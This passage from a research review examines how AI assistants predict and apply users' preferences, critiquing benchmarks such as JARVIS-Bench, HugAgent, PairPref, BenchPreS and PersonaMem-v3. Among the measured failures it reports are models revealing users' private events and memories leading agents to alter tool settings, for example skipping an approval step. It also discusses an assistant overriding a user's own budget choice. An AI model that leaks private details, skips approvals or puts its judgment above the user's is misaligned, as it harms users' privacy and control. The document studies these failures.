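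The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the aim is to simulate a population. But a good forecast should vary less than the answers it predicts, for the same reason that an assistant with weak evidence about a user should stay close to the population default. Forecasts that correlate at 0.20 with people's answers are most accurate when they vary only a fifth as much as those answers.

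Results also varied widely around the average, depending on the outcome. On one measure of how little control people felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full answers. Correlations were generally higher for personality and social questions, probably because the original survey had 279 questions about personality. They were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer would make a person look good.

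The choice of model made little difference. The researchers tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation for any version was 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full answers worked nearly as well. Newer models may do better, but a stronger model can't recover information missing from a person's old answers.

An earlier study of more than 1,000 digital twins reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that it correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions, instead of comparing people on the same question. That kind of correlation can be high even if a twin reflects nothing specific to its person. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy paying taxes, so a twin that gave the typical answer to every question would still produce a high correlation.

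Personal writing has not been a better basis for predictions than survey answers. Di Cursi and colleagues had models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire with and without those people's Facebook posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and adding more text didn't steadily reduce the error. When the models were given a person's actual trait scores instead, GPT-4 produced matching answers fairly well, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So at least some of the difficulty was in inferring a person's traits from their writing.

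### Predictions from a daily log

An assistant is more likely to have a record of what Denise does than to have her answers to 500 questions. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, a test built from records like this. Participants used a phone app to log their meals, work, travel, shopping, sleep and entertainment, and 42 of them kept usable logs for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 questions about their preferences in different areas of life. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

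Fifty-four language models predicted the answers. Average accuracy was 34.8 percent with no information about the person and 47.2 percent with the full log. Adding a profile of the person raised it by another 3.5 points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 55.0 percent from the log alone.

But a language model invented about half the events in the logs. People don't record everything they do, so the researchers filled the gaps with plausible events. They first had a model read each participant's 100 answers and summarize the preferences behind them. They then used the summary to plan and write events that contained clues to those preferences. They told the model not to restate the survey questions, but the invented events still carried information from the answers that the tested models had to predict. For example, if a participant had said that they avoid crowds, an invented event might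 show them leaving a busy shop.

Zhang and colleagues reran the test for four models without the invented events. These were the percentages of correct predictions:

| Model | No log | Real events only | Real and invented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7 | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8 | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2 | 30.8 | 32.8 |

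In the table, most of the signal seems to come from the invented events, although the researchers conclude that these events strengthen a signal the real ones already contain. For the three stronger models, the full log raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points, but real events alone raised it by only 3 to 5. The weakest model did better with no log.

The shorter length of the log of real events doesn't explain the difference. The same three stronger models still scored 43.5 to 47.8 percent when they read only the first 14 days of real and invented events, at most half of the full log.

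JARVIS-Bench also includes a test of "cross-domain transfer", but its main results compare predictions in a domain with and without data from that domain. In one version, removing every leisure event from the logs lowered accuracy on leisure questions by an average of 12.8 points across three models. In another, giving the models only the leisure events and a few that fit no domain raised accuracy on leisure questions by 20.8 points compared with no log. These results show that leisure records help predict leisure preferences, but they don't show whether those records help predict what someone wants at work, although the researchers call leisure "the dominant transfer source".

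Removing the events about daily routines, such as waking and going to bed, lowered accuracy on questions about them by only 0.7 points, which could be a sign of transfer. Perhaps other events contained the same information, since someone who often eats dinner at eleven probably goes to bed late. But the model that planned the invented events had a summary covering every domain, so it could also have put clues about sleep into the events about meals.

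### From one policy debate to another

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) includes a cleaner test of transfer, in which language models predicted a person's views on one topic from that person's interview about another. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where). The models then predicted whether each person thought a certain factor, such as more reliable technology, would raise or lower their support for a policy.

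These were the percentages of correct predictions for two models:

| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5 | 50.9 |
| Someone else's interview on the same topic | 54.5 | 60.4 |
| The person's own interview on another topic | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 74.7 | 77.2 |

An interview on another topic made GPT-4o's predictions barely more accurate than demographics did, and made Qwen's about 5 points more accurate. Always giving the most common answer, which requires no personal information, was right 65.8 percent of the time, more often than either model. People's own earlier answers were a much better guide, matching their new answers 84.8 percent of the time when 13 participants answered again after two weeks.

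The models also predicted how people would respond to a hypothetical change, such as a rule that camera footage be kept for only two days. Here an interview on another topic helped GPT-4o somewhat more, raising accuracy from 39.8 percent with demographics to 44.6 percent. An interview on the same topic raised it to 63.1 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

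Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on associations within a topic instead of forming a consistent picture of the person. That may be right, but the results would look much the same if people's views on zoning don't follow from their views on healthcare. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure how strongly the same people's views on the topics are correlated. If the correlation is weak, no model could accurately predict one view from the other, even with a consistent picture of the person.

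The two models are also well behind today's best. Newer models tested on same-topic interviews, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, predicted people's existing views about as well as GPT-4o did, which suggests that the model was not the main limit on that task. The researchers tested transfer only with the two older models.

### More favorable results

Liu and colleagues tested whether AlignXplore+'s written summaries of people's preferences were still useful in a different application. One dataset recorded which replies to online posts people preferred, and the other recorded which news articles they clicked on. Summaries based on the reply data correctly predicted choices between two news articles 74.9 percent of the time. Summaries based on news clicks predicted which replies people preferred with 51.1 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing.

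However, the two datasets had no users in common. The researchers used a language model to represent each user's history as a list of numbers, then found the 1,000 pairs of users, one from each dataset, whose histories were most alike. They swapped the choices to be predicted within each pair, so the system read one person's history and predicted the other's choice.

This is like using Denise's restaurant bookings to predict the insurance choice of a stranger with similar records. A correct prediction shows that similar people choose similar things, but not that Denise's own preferences carry over from restaurants to insurance. The matching also favored pairs whose histories covered the same subjects. The test does show that a summary written from one kind of record can help predict another kind of choice, although AlignXplore+ was trained on both kinds of data. Liu and colleagues think prediction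 in the opposite direction failed because news clicks reveal much less detail than preferences among replies.

Wang and colleagues, whose system combines written summaries with LoRA tables, held out politics, music, finance, beauty and food during training. An automatic evaluator rated the system's answer above a reference answer in 79.4 percent of comparisons in familiar domains and about 73 percent in the new ones. The smallest drop among competing methods was 11.4 points. On another benchmark, where the researchers checked the evaluator against human judgments, their system dropped 5.5 points.

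Every system was given five examples from the new domain. Without them, Wang and colleagues' system won 59.5 percent of comparisons in that domain, so the examples added about 14 points, more than twice the remaining gap between familiar and new domains. In a separate comparison, a single example raised the win rate from 54.7 to 66.9 percent. This fits the estimate that one choice in the right kind of situation can be as useful for prediction as a long record of other choices. Denise's assistant might gain more from her reaction to one sample plan than from another year of flights.

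History from other domains seemed to help. The system won 43.5 percent of comparisons for people with no history, 16 percentage points fewer than when it had a history but no examples from the new domain. The two figures come from separate tests, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the history helped.

An answer may also score well because it mentions the user's interests, whether or not the user would find it helpful. In one example, a user asks how to relax after a busy day. The system suggests walking through a historic neighborhood, reading some history and ending with bubble tea, all based on interests in the user's record. A program that looks for signs of personalization would probably give this answer a high score, even though the user might have preferred to go to bed.

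Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACIFIC*, propose using personality to connect preferences that have no subject in common. A conscientious person might want both a detailed travel itinerary and a structured online course, for example. The researchers gave language models five preferences from unrelated subjects, then had them answer a multiple-choice question as the user would. They used an existing benchmark and a new dataset that covers high and low levels of all the Big Five traits equally. These were the percentages of correct answers:

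| Preferences the model saw | Existing benchmark | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 25.8 |
| Five that reflected various traits | 67.5 | 29.3 |
| Five that reflected the same trait as the answer | 82.5 | 63.0 |
| The same five, plus some that didn't match | 72.9 | 61.8 |

On the existing benchmark, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 82.5 percent when the preferences shared a trait. But it rose by 21 of those 36 points even when the preferences reflected various traits. The AI may have inferred from them that the user had unusual wishes, so the obvious answer was probably wrong. The new dataset isolates the effect of a shared trait better, because preferences with various traits raised accuracy there by only 3.5 points.

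Language models, not real users, wrote these preferences, and the researchers grouped them by personality trait. The five preferences and the right answer belong to the same "user" only because they have the same label. The results therefore show that a model can recognize a trait in several preferences and apply it to another, but not that real people's preferences follow their traits so closely.

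Zhao and colleagues gave 15 people a personality test, then showed them questions that matched their strongest trait. Participants preferred the answer intended for that trait 91 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the answers appeal to people with the trait, but the method also requires that people without the trait like them less, which these results don't show.

Trait questionnaires usually correlate with behavior at 0.20 to 0.30. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at 0.30 with each of six preferences, which have nothing else in common. Any two of them would then correlate at only 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. The average of five would correlate with the sixth at 0.17, by the formula for predicting one response from an average of others. If the sixth preference were a choice between two options and people split evenly between them, an assistant given the other five would predict a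 person's choice correctly about 55 percent of the time.

Real records also lack trait labels, so the system has to find the relevant preferences itself. When the researchers removed the labels from their new dataset, the system was 30 percent accurate with an ordinary search for similar text and 43 percent accurate with a search they had trained to look for shared traits.

### Simulated users who are too consistent

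Simulated users are cheap to create, and their creators always know the right answer. Typically, a language model writes a short profile, then uses it to write both the user's history and the choices that a system has to predict. This makes the history a much better guide to the choices than it would be for a real person. A simulated Denise whose profile describes her as taking risks to save money will buy nonrefundable fares and choose a high deductible. The real Denise also thinks about her parents' hospital bills, but the simulated one won't unless someone includes them in the profile. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that synthetic users can be coherent but lack the contradictions and irregular habits of real people.

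Developers who rely on such users may build systems that transfer preferences too readily. Suppose a developer tunes an assistant on simulated users whose choices in two domains correlate at 0.80. If the choices in both domains vary by the same amount, the best forecast moves 80 percent of the way from the population average toward what the user's record suggests. Now suppose that real people's choices in the two domains correlate at only 0.16. Compared with predicting the average for everybody, the squared error of a forecast is:

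relative error = 1 − 2 × weight × correlation + weight²

On the simulated users, a weight of 0.80 gives an error of 1 − 1.28 + 0.64, or 0.36, so the assistant appears to remove almost two-thirds of the error. On real people, the same weight gives 1 − 0.256 + 0.64, or 1.38, so the assistant's error would be 38 percent larger than if it had ignored their records. The best weight for real people, 0.16, gives 0.97, a small improvement over ignoring the records. More tests on simulated users would not reveal the problem, because the error there would still be 0.36.

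Basing each simulated user on a real person doesn't fully solve this. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were built from real people's answers, but their responses reflected knowledge those people lacked and were more socially desirable. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one testing the same effect, perhaps because the model's training data described the classic one. A developer who tested an insurance assistant on such twins might underestimate how often people keep the plan they have.

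The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A system that works well for simulated users may therefore work less well for people the simulations represent poorly.

### How the results compare with the limits from psychology

If people's responses in different kinds of situations correlate at 0.16, an assistant that had seen one choice in each of 20 kinds could predict a choice in another kind with a correlation of 0.36. Perfect knowledge of the person's general tendency would raise this to 0.40. The digital twins had far more than 20 answers, but their average correlation was 0.197. On an evenly split choice, a correlation of 0.197 would give an accuracy of 56 percent, compared with 62 percent for a correlation of 0.36.

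The gap may be smaller than it looks, because general tendencies accounted for only 6 percent of the variation, rather than 16, in the repeated survey answers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed. That lowers the ceiling to 0.25. The twins came close to that ceiling, and the best version came even closer.

But the twins could also use specific answers related to the new questions, which should have let them exceed a ceiling based on general tendencies alone. Ahn and colleagues' statistical model reached 0.39 that way, although it relied on data from other people that would not exist for an entirely new question. Still, the comparison suggests that language models miss some usable information, and that people's inconsistency is not the only reason for the low correlations.

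Predictions in HugAgent were much better within a topic than between topics, which fits the pattern that psychology predicts. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 16 points when it had to use evidence from another topic, while the estimated ceilings for familiar and new kinds of situations are only 9 points apart, at 72 and 63 percent. These gaps are hard to compare because the ceilings assume evenly split choices, and HugAgent's answers were not evenly split. The within-topic questions also came from the same interview as the evidence, so they were closer to repeated questions than most familiar tasks would be.

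JARVIS-Bench can't show how much a real log should help. Given only real events, the three stronger models gained less than the 12 points the estimate allows for evidence from 20 kinds of situations, even though the logs included events from the domains being tested. But the estimate is for questions with two options, and the survey questions had four. A month of logs may also contain little about many of the preferences in the survey.

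The most favorable results are well above what should be possible for real people, given the psychological evidence. If the news choices in Liu and colleagues' test were evenly split, an accuracy of 74.9 percent would require a correlation of about 0.70 between a person's taste in replies to online posts and their taste in news. The correlation between Alcoa employees' choices of short-term and long-term disability insurance was only 0.59, even though those were nearly the same decision. It seems unlikely that taste in replies and taste in news are more closely related than that, so much of the result probably comes from pairing users who were already interested in the same subjects.

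## When a real preference does not apply

An assistant can know what Denise likes and still be wrong to act on it. Suppose its notes correctly show that she likes short, blunt letters, and she asks for help writing to a colleague whose husband has just died. She would still want bluntness in a complaint to an airline, but that preference shouldn't guide this letter. Researchers call this mistake over-personalization, which means using personal information where it is irrelevant or inappropriate, or giving it too much weight.

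Some exceptions are part of a person's own if-then signature, and a better record would include them. Others depend on facts that no record of Denise could contain, such as who will read the letter. The assistant then has to judge from the situation alone whether the preference applies.

### The PairPref test

PairPref, the test by Lu and colleagues with the coffee drinker at the market counter, isolates this judgment by changing only the situation. Each of its 1,227 pairs combines one preference and one request with two situations. In one pair, a user who enjoys only mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. Nobody else is eating from the user's bowl in the first situation, while in the second, someone is sharing it and has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the order in the first situation but not in the second.

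A model is never told whether the preference applies in a given situation, so it has to infer this. The situations differ in details such as who is present, who will benefit, how much time or money is available and how the user feels. The model also gets 15 other memories about the user, with an instruction to use memories when they are relevant and not to force them into the answer.

In the first part of the test, the model chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without saying so, and one answers an unrelated question. The model succeeds on a pair if it chooses the reply that follows the preference in the first situation and either of the two that depart from it in the second. A model choosing at random would succeed on 12.5 percent of pairs (1/4 × 2/4), and one that always followed the preference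 would succeed on none.

In the second part, the model writes its own answers. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rates how much each answer relies on the preference, giving it 0 (not at all), 0.5 (implicitly) or 1 (explicitly or centrally). It also judges whether the answer suits the situation. A pair counts as a success only if the first answer scores at least 0.5, the second scores 0, and both suit their situations.

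These were the results, as percentages of pairs:

| Model | Chose the right reply both times | Wrote a suitable answer both times | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
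| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked first at choosing replies but only sixth at writing them. In 89 percent of the pairs where it chose correctly both times, it still used the preference in both of its written answers.

In the coffee example, the user drinks only hand-poured coffee. When the user had plenty of credit on a wristband, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply that recommended a pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, it correctly chose the reply that recommended the house drip coffee. But when it wrote its own answer for the second situation, it kept to the preference and did not recommend any coffee from the counter. It began "Skip the urn", suggested spending the credit on a pastry or something pickled, and proposed walking to another shop that pours coffee to order.

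The two success rates are not directly comparable because choosing is easier. One of the replies shows how to set the preference aside, and the situations themselves contain hints. When Lu and colleagues removed all the memories, five models still chose the reply that matched the preference in 30 to 40 percent of the first situations, but in only 2 to 3 percent of the second. The gap between the two was more than half as large as it was with memories, so a large part of the apparent skill at choosing doesn't require knowing the preference.

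A written answer fails if it relies on the preference in the second situation, even implicitly. Answers that match the preference by coincidence explain little of the result. In the second situation, six models averaged 65 to 84 out of 100 for use of the preference with memories and 8 to 16 without them.

The researchers also left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if they have company. A real user might welcome such an answer. But even if every pair they left out counted as a success, no model would have succeeded on more than about 29 percent of pairs.

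### Recipients, relevance, repetition and sensitive information

PairPref mostly concerns what an assistant recommends. A preference about style can be just as out of place when the assistant writes to someone else on the user's behalf. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines 10 invented users with 39 formal tasks, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to the Internal Revenue Service or applying for a bank loan. Each user has five preferences, covering the assistant's role, format, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and what name to use. Bold type might be fine in a letter to a tax agent, but jokes would not be.

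The researchers measured how often models applied a user's preferences when they suited the task and when they didn't. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89 percent of the suitable preferences and 86 percent of the unsuitable ones, so it barely distinguished between them. One model explained a user's rental history to a screening company in the voice of a comedian, and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Every model could list all of the user's preferences when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors.

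The four largest models that Yoon and colleagues tested all applied 87 to 89 percent of the suitable preferences, but they misapplied anywhere from 41 percent (GPT-5.2) to 86 percent of the unsuitable ones. These four therefore don't fit the paper's conclusion that models which apply more suitable preferences also misapply more unsuitable ones. Their results show that a model can avoid many of these mistakes without giving up useful personalization. The models are about a year old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

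A prompt that told models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86 to 13 percent, while its use of suitable preferences fell only from 89 to 85 percent. A similar instruction helped much less in PairPref. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers 54 percent of the time, down from 71 percent, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so slightly more often than without it. The kind of preference may explain the difference. A joke is plainly wrong in a letter to a court clerk, and a model can delete it without changing the rest of the letter, but to set aside a taste in food, the model has to recommend a different meal.

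Even when the user is the only person involved, a preference may have nothing to do with the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RPEval, a test that sorts preferences by how much they should matter to a request. Being vegetarian should dominate a restaurant recommendation. A liking for spicy food should support a recommendation without ruling out others. A system should ignore a fondness for music with a strong rhythm when the user wants something to fall asleep to, although a search for music preferences would probably retrieve that fondness.

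When the right label was "ignore", people who had not seen the answers chose it 86 percent of the time. The four models chose it 6 to 38 percent of the time, even with a reminder to check whether each memory applied. The models rarely left out a preference the user needed.

Repetition is harder to classify as a mistake. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, asked models related questions about a user's interests and measured how similar the answers were:

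repetition score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of answers

A higher score means more varied answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72 out of 100 without memory and 54 to 63 with four different memory systems. But similar answers can be right. If a vegetarian asks about dinner on four evenings, all four suggestions should be vegetarian. The score doesn't separate this kind of repetition from needless repetition, such as mentioning the user's dog in every answer.

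*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by checking whether a chatbot stopped bringing up a preference it had already used several times. Eight combinations of models and memory methods scored 80 to 98 out of 100, so newer models seem fairly good at this.

The same models had more trouble with sensitive information. Jiang and colleagues built histories for 200 users from pooled records of more than a million social media interactions, then added invented events such as a breakup, surgery or the loss of a job. A good answer had to help the user without mentioning the event. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6 percent of cases when it read the full history, and in 6.5 percent when it read short notes it had written from the history.

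Notes don't improve every model's restraint, though. On a combined score for three kinds of restraint, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 57.0 with the full history to 69.9 with notes, while GPT-5.5 fell from 75.4 to 71.0. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats anything in a tidy profile as safe to use, whereas Gemini treats it as background. Denise's assistant might reasonably keep her parents' hospital bills in its notes because they help explain her choice of insurance. If she then asks for a hotel near a hospital, the assistant might or might not mention the bills, depending on which model it uses.

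### Why models apply preferences that don't fit

One proposed cause is that models pay too much attention to memories. Attention here means the weight a language model gives each part of the prompt when producing its next word. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question. This is consistent with overuse but doesn't establish it, because a model also has to attend to a memory to use it well. The researchers didn't test whether reducing this attention improved the answers.

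Experiments that changed the memories give better evidence, and they suggest that what memories contain matters more than how many there are. When Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 memories to 5, four of the five models they tested chose the preference more often in the wrong situation. Moving the memories to a different part of the prompt didn't help either. Jiang and colleagues added 40 posts about sensitive events to the models' notes, which lowered restraint by 5.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.5 for GPT-5.5. Adding 40 ordinary posts changed the scores by less than a point.

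Feng and colleagues propose a related cause, attraction bias, which is models' tendency to reuse words and styles already in the prompt. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from an irrelevant preference, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more likely, and the answer drifted toward a party. They also argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did ignore fewer than GPT-4.1 (12 percent compared with 28), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, ignored the fewest, at 6 percent. Four models from different companies are also too few to establish such a trend.

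Memory systems may also retrieve the wrong things. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user who often talks about cooking asks how two internet protocols, HTTP and HTTPS, differ. For questions like this, memory systems still returned memories, most of them only faintly similar to the question, and the models used them in their answers. GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 for avoiding irrelevant personal details when it had no memory, and 38 to 78 with the four memory systems. The near-perfect score is expected, because a model without memory has no personal details to insert, but the differences between the four systems show that the choice of system matters.

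Better retrieval would not solve the problem in PairPref. The preference is about the same subject as the request in both situations, and an automatic check marked it as relevant to both in 98.6 percent of pairs. A system that kept only relevant memories would therefore keep nearly all of these preferences. Denise's taste in letters is also relevant to every letter she asks for, including the one to her bereaved colleague.

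The best-tested explanation is that models become biased toward applying preferences when they have to write an answer. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* compared how four models handled preferences when they only labeled them "apply" or "suppress" and when they wrote answers. In the BenchPreS tasks, Gemma-4-31B correctly labeled 99 percent of the preferences it should suppress. Yet when it wrote the messages, a judge scored their use of those same preferences at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

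The model might fail because it loses track of whether the preference applies, decides wrongly whether to use it, or decides correctly but doesn't follow the decision. To check the first possibility, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier could still distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences when the prompt asked for a written answer, so the internal activity still contained that information.

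Each model then labeled the preferences and wrote the answer in a single response. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models more often made a wrong decision and followed it than made a right one and ignored it. The decisions also changed. In the BenchPreS tasks, Ministral-3-8B correctly decided to suppress 84 percent of unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19 percent when it also had to write an answer.

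To see what had changed, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to the two labels:

decision score = log(probability of "apply") − log(probability of "suppress")

A positive score means the model is more likely to choose "apply" than not. For Qwen3.5-27B, an instruction to write an answer after choosing the label raised the score in the BenchPreS tasks by an average of 1.26, before the model had written any of the answer. That multiplies the odds of "apply" by e^1.26, or about 3.5, which would raise a 30 percent chance of "apply" to 60 percent. When the instruction was to write the fixed phrase "Task completed." instead of an answer, the score rose by only about 0.1, so merely having a second step accounts for little of the shift.

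The scores rose for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen suitable preference scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one, and in 11 of 12 comparisons the change was within the range they attributed to noise. The change was slightly negative in nine of the 12, so the models may have become a little worse at telling the two apart. Most of the effect, though, resembles a lower threshold for accepting any preference, which lets through more suitable ones but also more unsuitable ones.

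If the shift causes the mistakes, reversing it should reduce them. When the researchers subtracted the average shift from Ministral-3-8B's scores, the share of unsuitable preferences the model suppressed rose from 15 to 71 percent on BenchPreS tasks held back for testing. They also had the models make their decisions in a separate request, then gave them those decisions before they wrote. On the same tasks, this lowered the judge's scores for use of unsuitable preferences from 9.0–9.5 to 1.1–3.3.

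On RPEval, however, scores fell only from a range of 6.2–8.9 to 4.5–6.2 after a separate decision. This is partly because the models found those decisions harder, and removing the bias can't help a model that misjudges the situation. Even when they only had to label preferences, the models correctly suppressed just 66 to 81 percent of the unsuitable ones.

This explanation fits the gap between choosing and writing in PairPref. A classifier that only labeled whether the preference applied, without writing an answer, marked it as applicable in 88 percent of the first situations and 25 percent of the second. But the evidence for the bias itself comes from open-weight models (whose internal numbers anyone can download) with at most 31 billion parameters. Nobody has yet measured the same shift in Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose makers don't release those numbers.

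More reasoning doesn't appear to solve the problem. When the researchers let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, the judge's score for unsuitable preferences in the BenchPreS tasks barely changed, from 8.04 with the least reasoning to 8.06 with the most. Lu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model may treat a preference as a requirement and use its reasoning to find a way to satisfy it. The walk to another coffee shop looks like such a workaround.

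### Who decides that a preference should yield

The coffee drinker might have agreed with Claude Opus 5, since someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee could well prefer a pastry to a cup from an urn. PairPref counts the answer as a failure because its creators decided that the limited credit should override the preference. The user is invented, as are the users in BenchPreS and RPEval, so nobody could ask them.

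How much this matters depends on why the preference should not apply. The person sharing the noodles and the colleague who will read Denise's letter have their own interests, so a user's taste can't decide those cases alone. About 41 percent of the pairs in PairPref change who is present or who will benefit. Many of the others concern only the user's own budget, tiredness or mood, which the user is normally the best judge of. If Denise is willing to pay more than she planned for the insurance she likes, an assistant that holds her to the original budget is putting its own judgment above hers.

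Language models produced most of the labels, with limited human checks. For PairPref, GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them. The researchers revised the situations in 107 of 200 pairs, and two people then reviewed all 200. Both reviewers agreed with the original labels for 180 pairs and thought the labels should be reversed for 16. The researchers had revised all 16 of those pairs, so the revisions may have introduced some of the errors. Both reviewers also rejected all four replies in 20 of the 400 situations. These checks support most of the labels, but the researchers tested the models on the unrevised pairs, and no one checked DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings of the written answers.

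RPEval's procedure favored the model that wrote its labels. GPT-4.1 labeled each preference, and two people labeled about 1,000 of the examples without seeing its answers. Anyone who disagreed with GPT-4.1 then read its explanation and could either admit a mistake or keep their own label. If everyone who disagreed admitted a mistake, the researchers kept GPT-4.1's label. Otherwise they discarded the example, so a person's objection could never change a label. This affected few examples, since about 92 percent had full agreement at the start, but it makes the final labels look more certain than people's first judgments were. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no perfectly objective standard for such judgments.

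BenchPreS kept only the preferences that three of its authors all labeled the same way. It also dropped tasks where the answer might depend on culture or a personal relationship, such as negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out the cases where an assistant most needs good judgment. Denise's letter to her colleague would probably have been left out too. Some grieving people would find a short, plain note kinder than a long one, and Denise, unlike the assistant, knows her colleague.

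How an assistant uses memories also depends on the rules its maker sets. Yoon and colleagues gave every model, including those from Google and Anthropic, its memories in a format that OpenAI was using in September 2025, so their results may not match how Google's and Anthropic's own assistants behaved.

Researchers at Meta, which runs both social networks and an AI assistant, led the work on PersonaMem-v3, and its scoring rules reflect what they consider good use of memory. An answer fails outright if it raises a topic the user has recently rejected, reveals private information without a clear need, relies on an outdated preference, or announces what the AI knows about the user with a phrase like "I know you like X". Judges also score whether the answer uses the right amount of personal information and treats other people appropriately. These rules are for a research test, not for Meta's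 products. The outright failures are fairly easy to define, but the rules leave it to the judge to decide what counts as treating other people appropriately, which includes whether Denise's letter should be blunt.

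## Detecting failed transfer and responding to it

If Denise's flight choices are a bad guide to her choice of insurance, her flight records won't show it. The assistant needs other signs that its knowledge of her doesn't fit the new task, and a rule for what to do when it finds one. Several signs are easy to calculate, but each misses some failures and raises some false alarms.

### Distance from past tasks

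An assistant can first check whether the new task resembles anything in its records. The usual measure is the one that memory systems use for retrieval. It treats the lists of numbers for the request (*q*) and a memory (*m*) as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (length of *q* × length of *m*)

Two lists score 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. If even the closest memory scores low, the assistant can treat the task as unfamiliar.

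Suppose each list has only three numbers, for travel, health and the size of a possible loss. Denise's insurance request is (0, 2, 1). A memory that she likes healthy restaurants is (0, 2, 0), and a memory that she pays for an extra hotel night before presentations is (2, 0, 1). The restaurant memory scores 0.89 and the hotel memory scores 0.20, although the hotel memory is much better evidence about insurance. Multiplying the loss number in every list by five would change the scores to 0.37 for the restaurant memory and 0.86 for the hotel memory. Real lists have hundreds of unlabeled numbers, so a designer can't simply increase the right one.

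Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested what happens when systems choose memories this way. They gave six language models true memories from an unrelated part of a user's life and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the memories improperly affected the answers. They also tested whether traits such as impatience changed the settings of tools, for example by skipping an approval step. These were the percentages of failures with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memories in files:

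| Model | Unrelated memory affected the answer | Wrong tool settings, no memory | Wrong tool settings, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.5 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.5 | 45.7 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.0 | 48.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 22.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0 | 28.6 | 37.1 |

Unrelated memories rarely affected GPT-5.1's answers, so the harm depends on the model as well as the search. Because the test cases contained memories that should not matter, these rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

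The researchers then added a filter called MemGate, a small network that uses the request to reduce some of the numbers in each memory's list before the system compares them. They trained it on 1,640 examples, each with a suitable memory and an unsuitable one. For GPT-4o-mini, it cut the influence of unrelated memories from 27.0 to 3.5 percent. It also reduced failures to use helpful memories from 14.3 to 6.7 percent, so it wasn't simply blocking everything. But wrong tool settings fell only to 54.3 percent, and the model's tendency to agree with the user's stored beliefs barely changed. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples, MemGate learned which memories usually suit a request, but not how Denise differs from other people.

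*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains why measuring distance leads to errors that better engineering can't fully remove. Only a few of the numbers in a list separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a system usually can't learn which ones without examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Denise's assistant has the same difficulty, because her past bookings don't show whether insurance differs from them in a way that matters to her.

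A company with many users could measure the distance between two situations by how closely people's choices in them correlate, instead of by how similar their wording is. At Alcoa, employees' choices of health insurance and retirement investments correlated at only 0.06, so this measure would place the two far apart even though both concern money.

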